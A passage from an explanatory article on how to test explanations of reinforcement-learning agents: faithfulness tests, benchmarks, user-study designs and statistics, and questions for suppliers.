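The result depends on how engineers measure similarity between maps. Huber and colleagues calibrated their three measures on pairs of random maps, so that unrelated maps would score close to 0. Even so, LIME seemed to fail on one measure, which responds to the edges between segments. LIME divides a screen into the same segments every time, so two maps could score as similar even if they ranked the segments differently.

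Passing the test proves little, because a program that coloured pixels at random would also pass, since its maps would change every time. But the test is good at detecting explanations that ignore the network, including written ones. For example, a program that learned to imitate people's commentary would still write "I'm going to fetch the key" for a network with random weights, as long as the screen and the action stayed the same.

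### Deleting or restoring the marked pixels

If an explanation marks the right pixels, deleting them should quickly change the network's output, and restoring them to a hidden screen should quickly bring it back:

1. Rank the pixels by the importance the explanation gives them.
2. Delete them in small batches, starting with the most important, or hide the whole screen and restore them in the same order.
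3. After each batch, record the network's output for the original action.
4. Repeat the test with a random ranking and with a different way of hiding pixels.

Deleting part of an image creates an image that the network never saw in training. Suppose an explanation marks a patch of empty floor as important, and an engineer paints the patch black to test this. If the network responds to the black patch as it would to the skull, the agent jumps. The test then counts the floor as important, although the agent reacted to the black paint.

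Saulières describes a test in which an agent plays Connect Four and sees only the squares that an explanation marks as important. The more games it wins, the better the explanation. Engineers can train such an agent on partly hidden boards from the start so that hidden squares are familiar to it, but the test then applies to that agent and not to one that always sees the whole board.

With sparse reward, the Q-values of moving and waiting are so close that one action's Q-value can recover almost fully while the agent still prefers the other action. A test of why the agent chose an action should therefore measure the difference between the actions' Q-values.

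A deletion test can also be partly circular, because many saliency methods themselves work by hiding pixels and measuring the effect. Huber and colleagues therefore restored pixels instead. They also used the restoring test to choose each method's settings, trying 4,918 combinations on ten screens each, which gave their maps an advantage in the final test.

### Disrupting the decisive steps

Explanations that mark decisive moments instead of pixels, such as StateMask's, need a different test:

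1. Run the agent and let the explanation mark, say, the five most important steps of each episode.
2. Restart from the same positions and replace the agent's actions at those steps with random ones.
3. Restart again and do the same at five steps chosen at random.
4. Compare the average returns.

The score is

$$D = \eta(\pi_{\text{random}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{marked}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the average return, "random" refers to the steps chosen at random and "marked" to those the explanation chose. A larger $D$ means that the marked steps mattered more than the random ones.

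This test can reject a correct explanation. If an explanation marks only the step at which the key-and-door agent picks up the key, $D$ is close to 0, because a single random action at that step reduces the agent's reward hardly more than a random action on empty floor does.

Engineers could instead stop the agent from picking up the key for the whole episode, which would reduce its return to 0. But blocking the only ladder to the ledge would also reduce it to 0, so a longer disruption makes it harder to tell which step mattered. It may also put the agent in situations it never encountered in training, where it fails only because they are unfamiliar. StateMask relies on random actions, so it will do well when the test uses them too.

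### Shared benchmarks and measures of behaviour

Shared tests make explanation methods easier to compare. *XRL-Bench* (2024) provides five measures of fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and stability. An explanation is stable if it changes little between similar situations. Stability is desirable only up to a point, because a program that highlighted the key on every screen, regardless of what the agent did, would be perfectly stable. When a small change on the screen makes the agent switch from waiting to jumping, a faithful explanation may need to change too.

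None of these tests checks the meaning people attach to an explanation. For that, someone has to derive a prediction from it and edit the game, as Atrey and colleagues did for claims based on saliency maps. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, offer a way to state such predictions precisely. They define a behaviour measure as any function that gives each policy a number,

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R},$$

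where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies and a higher number means that a policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the key-and-door agent, a simple measure is the average probability of going left on a fixed set of screens $\mathcal{D}$:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\pi(\text{left} \mid o)\right]$$

An engineer could calculate $m$ for two sets of screens without the key icon, one with the key on the left and one with the key on the right. On every screen, the direct route to the key should begin with a step towards it. If the agent goes left to fetch the key, $m$ should be close to 1 for the first set and close to 0 for the second. If it responds only to the missing icon, $m$ will be close to 1 for both.

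The measure can be calculated without playing new games, because it uses only the agent's action probabilities on existing screens. But its usefulness depends on which screens are chosen, and it would not reveal the problem if the key were on the left in all of them. Rachum and colleagues analyse how three existing methods could be adapted to explain why $m$ is high, but do not provide a method that does so. They recommend comparing different kinds of explanation through user studies that measure success objectively.

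### Giving people a task

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people do. They describe tasks for people who debug agents and for people who work alongside them. This table combines several of their tasks with others that researchers have used or could use:

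| Task | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | People may guess the most common action, or the explanation may name the answer |
| Identify the agent's goal from a list | One goal may be easy to recognise from a superficial clue |
| Say what change would make the agent act differently | A counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer |
| Pick the better of two agents | People may be able to tell from the video alone |
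| Spot a planted fault | Real faults may be harder to find |
| Decide when to take over | People who always take over catch every failure |

Gyevnar and Towers note that predicting single actions has limited practical value when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of them to reach a goal. Someone could correctly predict that the key-and-door agent will step left and still not know that it needs a key. Asking people to predict the next subgoal would be more informative, but researchers have no agreed way to determine what an agent's subgoal is.

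The right task depends on the user. A remote operator has to decide when to take over, so a test for operators should count both missed failures and unnecessary interventions. Suppose operators watch 100 clips, 20 of which end in a failure unless someone intervenes:

| | Failures missed | Unnecessary takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| With explanations | 2 of 20 | 40 of 80 |

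The explanations prevent six failures but lead to 32 unnecessary takeovers. They are worthwhile only if a failure is more than 32 ÷ 6, or about 5.3, times as bad as an unnecessary takeover. That may be true of a collision but not of a dropped parcel.

An easy task can make an explanation look more useful than it is. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, participants judged whether an object saliency map matched a video they had just seen. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. Matching a map to a video requires people to recognise the objects, but not to understand why the agent acted. The improvement also shows that practice alone can raise scores, so researchers should vary the order in which people see different explanations.

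A good study compares people who see the agent's explanations with people who see none. Ideally, it also has a third group that sees the same kind of explanations taken from a different agent. If the third group does as well as the first, the real explanations probably helped only by making people look longer or think harder.

### Comparing types of explanation

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested 124 people without expertise in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple real-time strategy game and saw saliency maps, bars that split the expected return by type of reward, both, or neither. The researchers then scored how well each person understood the agent.

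People who saw both the bars and the maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but seeing only one of them did not significantly improve scores. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* also compares everyone who saw a given explanation with everyone who did not. In that comparison, the bars made a significant difference, but the smaller effect of the maps could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

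*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the journal article on the experiment, reports that combining the two explanations demanded disproportionately high mental effort. In some situations, people who saw both explanations predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group. An operator with only a few seconds might therefore do better with one explanation than with two.

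Saulières describes a 2024 study by Pierson and colleagues that compared four ways to summarise a policy: HIGHLIGHTS clips, the same clips with saliency maps, graphs of the agent's behaviour, and graphs combined with maps. In the thesis *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance And Perception*, Pierson reports that alternative explanations led to more correct answers about agents and their strategies. The most helpful explanation depended on the context.

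Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained deep Q-networks to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards. One agent learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose the goal from a list. Everyone answered four questions about each of four types of explanation, and guessing would give 25% correct answers:

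| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos let people do clearly better than guessing for all four goals. People shown the reward forecasts did well for the agent that tried to lose a life, answering correctly 50.5% of the time, but they could recognise that agent simply because its rewards were negative. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time.

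With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. The parts of the screen that influenced the network were apparently not the ones people expected to matter for a goal. This is strong evidence against using saliency maps to tell people what an agent is trying to achieve. It doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, or that they are useless for explaining a single action, which is what SARFA was designed to do.

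The study has several weaknesses. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the researchers did not check whether people were still paying attention later on. Towers had also helped develop the two explanations that did best, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Many researchers ask people whether they understood an explanation, liked it or trusted the agent more because of it. In the study by Towers and colleagues, these ratings would have been a poor guide to how accurately people answered questions. People felt they understood the sentences about the next action almost as well as the videos, but they got nearly twice as many answers right with the videos. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, even though those came second in accuracy.

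Confidence was also an unreliable sign that an answer was correct. With the sentences, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only 28% of those answers were correct. Of the 48 answers in which they were very confident, 20.8% were correct. An operator who is confident in a wrong answer might let an agent continue when it needs to be stopped.

Towers and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, so their results don't show that the explanations raised confidence. The user study of *ACTER* comes closer to showing this, because people preferred its explanations to simpler ones but were no better at diagnosing failures with them. Pierson found that people's reported trust did not directly correlate with their performance, and recommends measuring the two separately.

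Gyevnar and Towers say that ratings also depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. *XRL-Bench* adds that relying too much on human judgments may favour persuasive explanations, since people like simple ones. A simple but false sentence about fetching the key could easily get a higher rating than an accurate one about a missing icon.

Ratings are still useful because people may ignore an explanation they find tiresome. A low rating can reveal this problem, which a test with paid participants would miss. A developer could redesign the display of the reward forecasts, which received low ratings, and then test whether people still answer correctly.

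### How many participants are enough

Suppose 60% of people choose the better of two agents without an explanation, and researchers want to know whether an explanation raises this to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. If each person gives one answer, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

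$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.60 and $p_2$ is 0.75, while 1.96 and 0.84 are standard values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.1875)}{0.0225} \approx 149,$$

or about 150 people per group and 300 in total.

Published studies are usually much smaller. Anderson and colleagues had about 31 people per group, and Olson and colleagues had 30. With one answer per person, a study with 31 people per group would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, though it could reliably detect a rise to about 90%. Olson and colleagues found an even larger difference. If a study of this size finds no significant effect, the explanation may still be moderately useful.

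The largest gains may come from the least reliable studies. Wu and colleagues reported that their explanations improved the performance of people working with agents by 25.1% in a driving task and 16.9% in StarCraft II. The study had 14 participants, seven developers and seven end users. In a group of seven, one person who is unusually good at the task can noticeably change the average.

Researchers need fewer participants if each person answers many questions or tries several explanations. Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers per explanation from 100 people. However, answers from the same person tend to be similar, so these contain less information than one answer from each of 400 people. Comparing several explanations also increases the risk of false alarms. With four types of explanation, there are six pairwise comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a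 false alarm, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%.

Most researchers who propose an explanation method don't test it on people. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers (23%), and an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found them in 16 of 74 (22%). Saulières also counted 55 papers that compared their explanations with those of another method, so a buyer will often find no evidence that one product explains an agent better than another.

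### Questions for a supplier

A supplier may have little evidence beyond a convincing demonstration. The fourth request below is usually the most revealing, because a buyer can make it without access to the network's weights and can choose a change the supplier did not prepare for.

1. Which question does the explanation answer, and for whom? An explanation of one action is not evidence of the agent's goal or of when it will fail.
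2. Does it describe the network that makes the decisions, or a copy or simpler model? If it describes another model, ask how often the two choose different actions, separately for rare and dangerous ones.
3. Does it change when engineers randomise the network's weights? If it marks pixels or moments, does it beat a random choice, and does the result hold with another way of hiding pixels or disrupting actions?
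4. What does it predict about a situation that nobody has shown the agent yet? Choose the change yourself, such as moving the key, and ask the supplier to write down the prediction before running the agent.
5. What never varied in training or in the tests? The explanation may be wrong as soon as one of those things changes.
6. Which people tested it, and on what task? Results from developers who had several minutes don't show that it will help an operator who has five seconds.
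7. How many people were in each group, and how well did the group without explanations do? Ask for correct answers and, for operators, both missed failures and unnecessary takeovers. Ratings of trust or satisfaction are no substitute.
8. How often were people confident and wrong? Ask to see examples, and find out whether the display would have warned them.
9. Will the supplier repeat the tests after retraining the agent? New weights can make an old explanation false even if the agent's average score stays the same.
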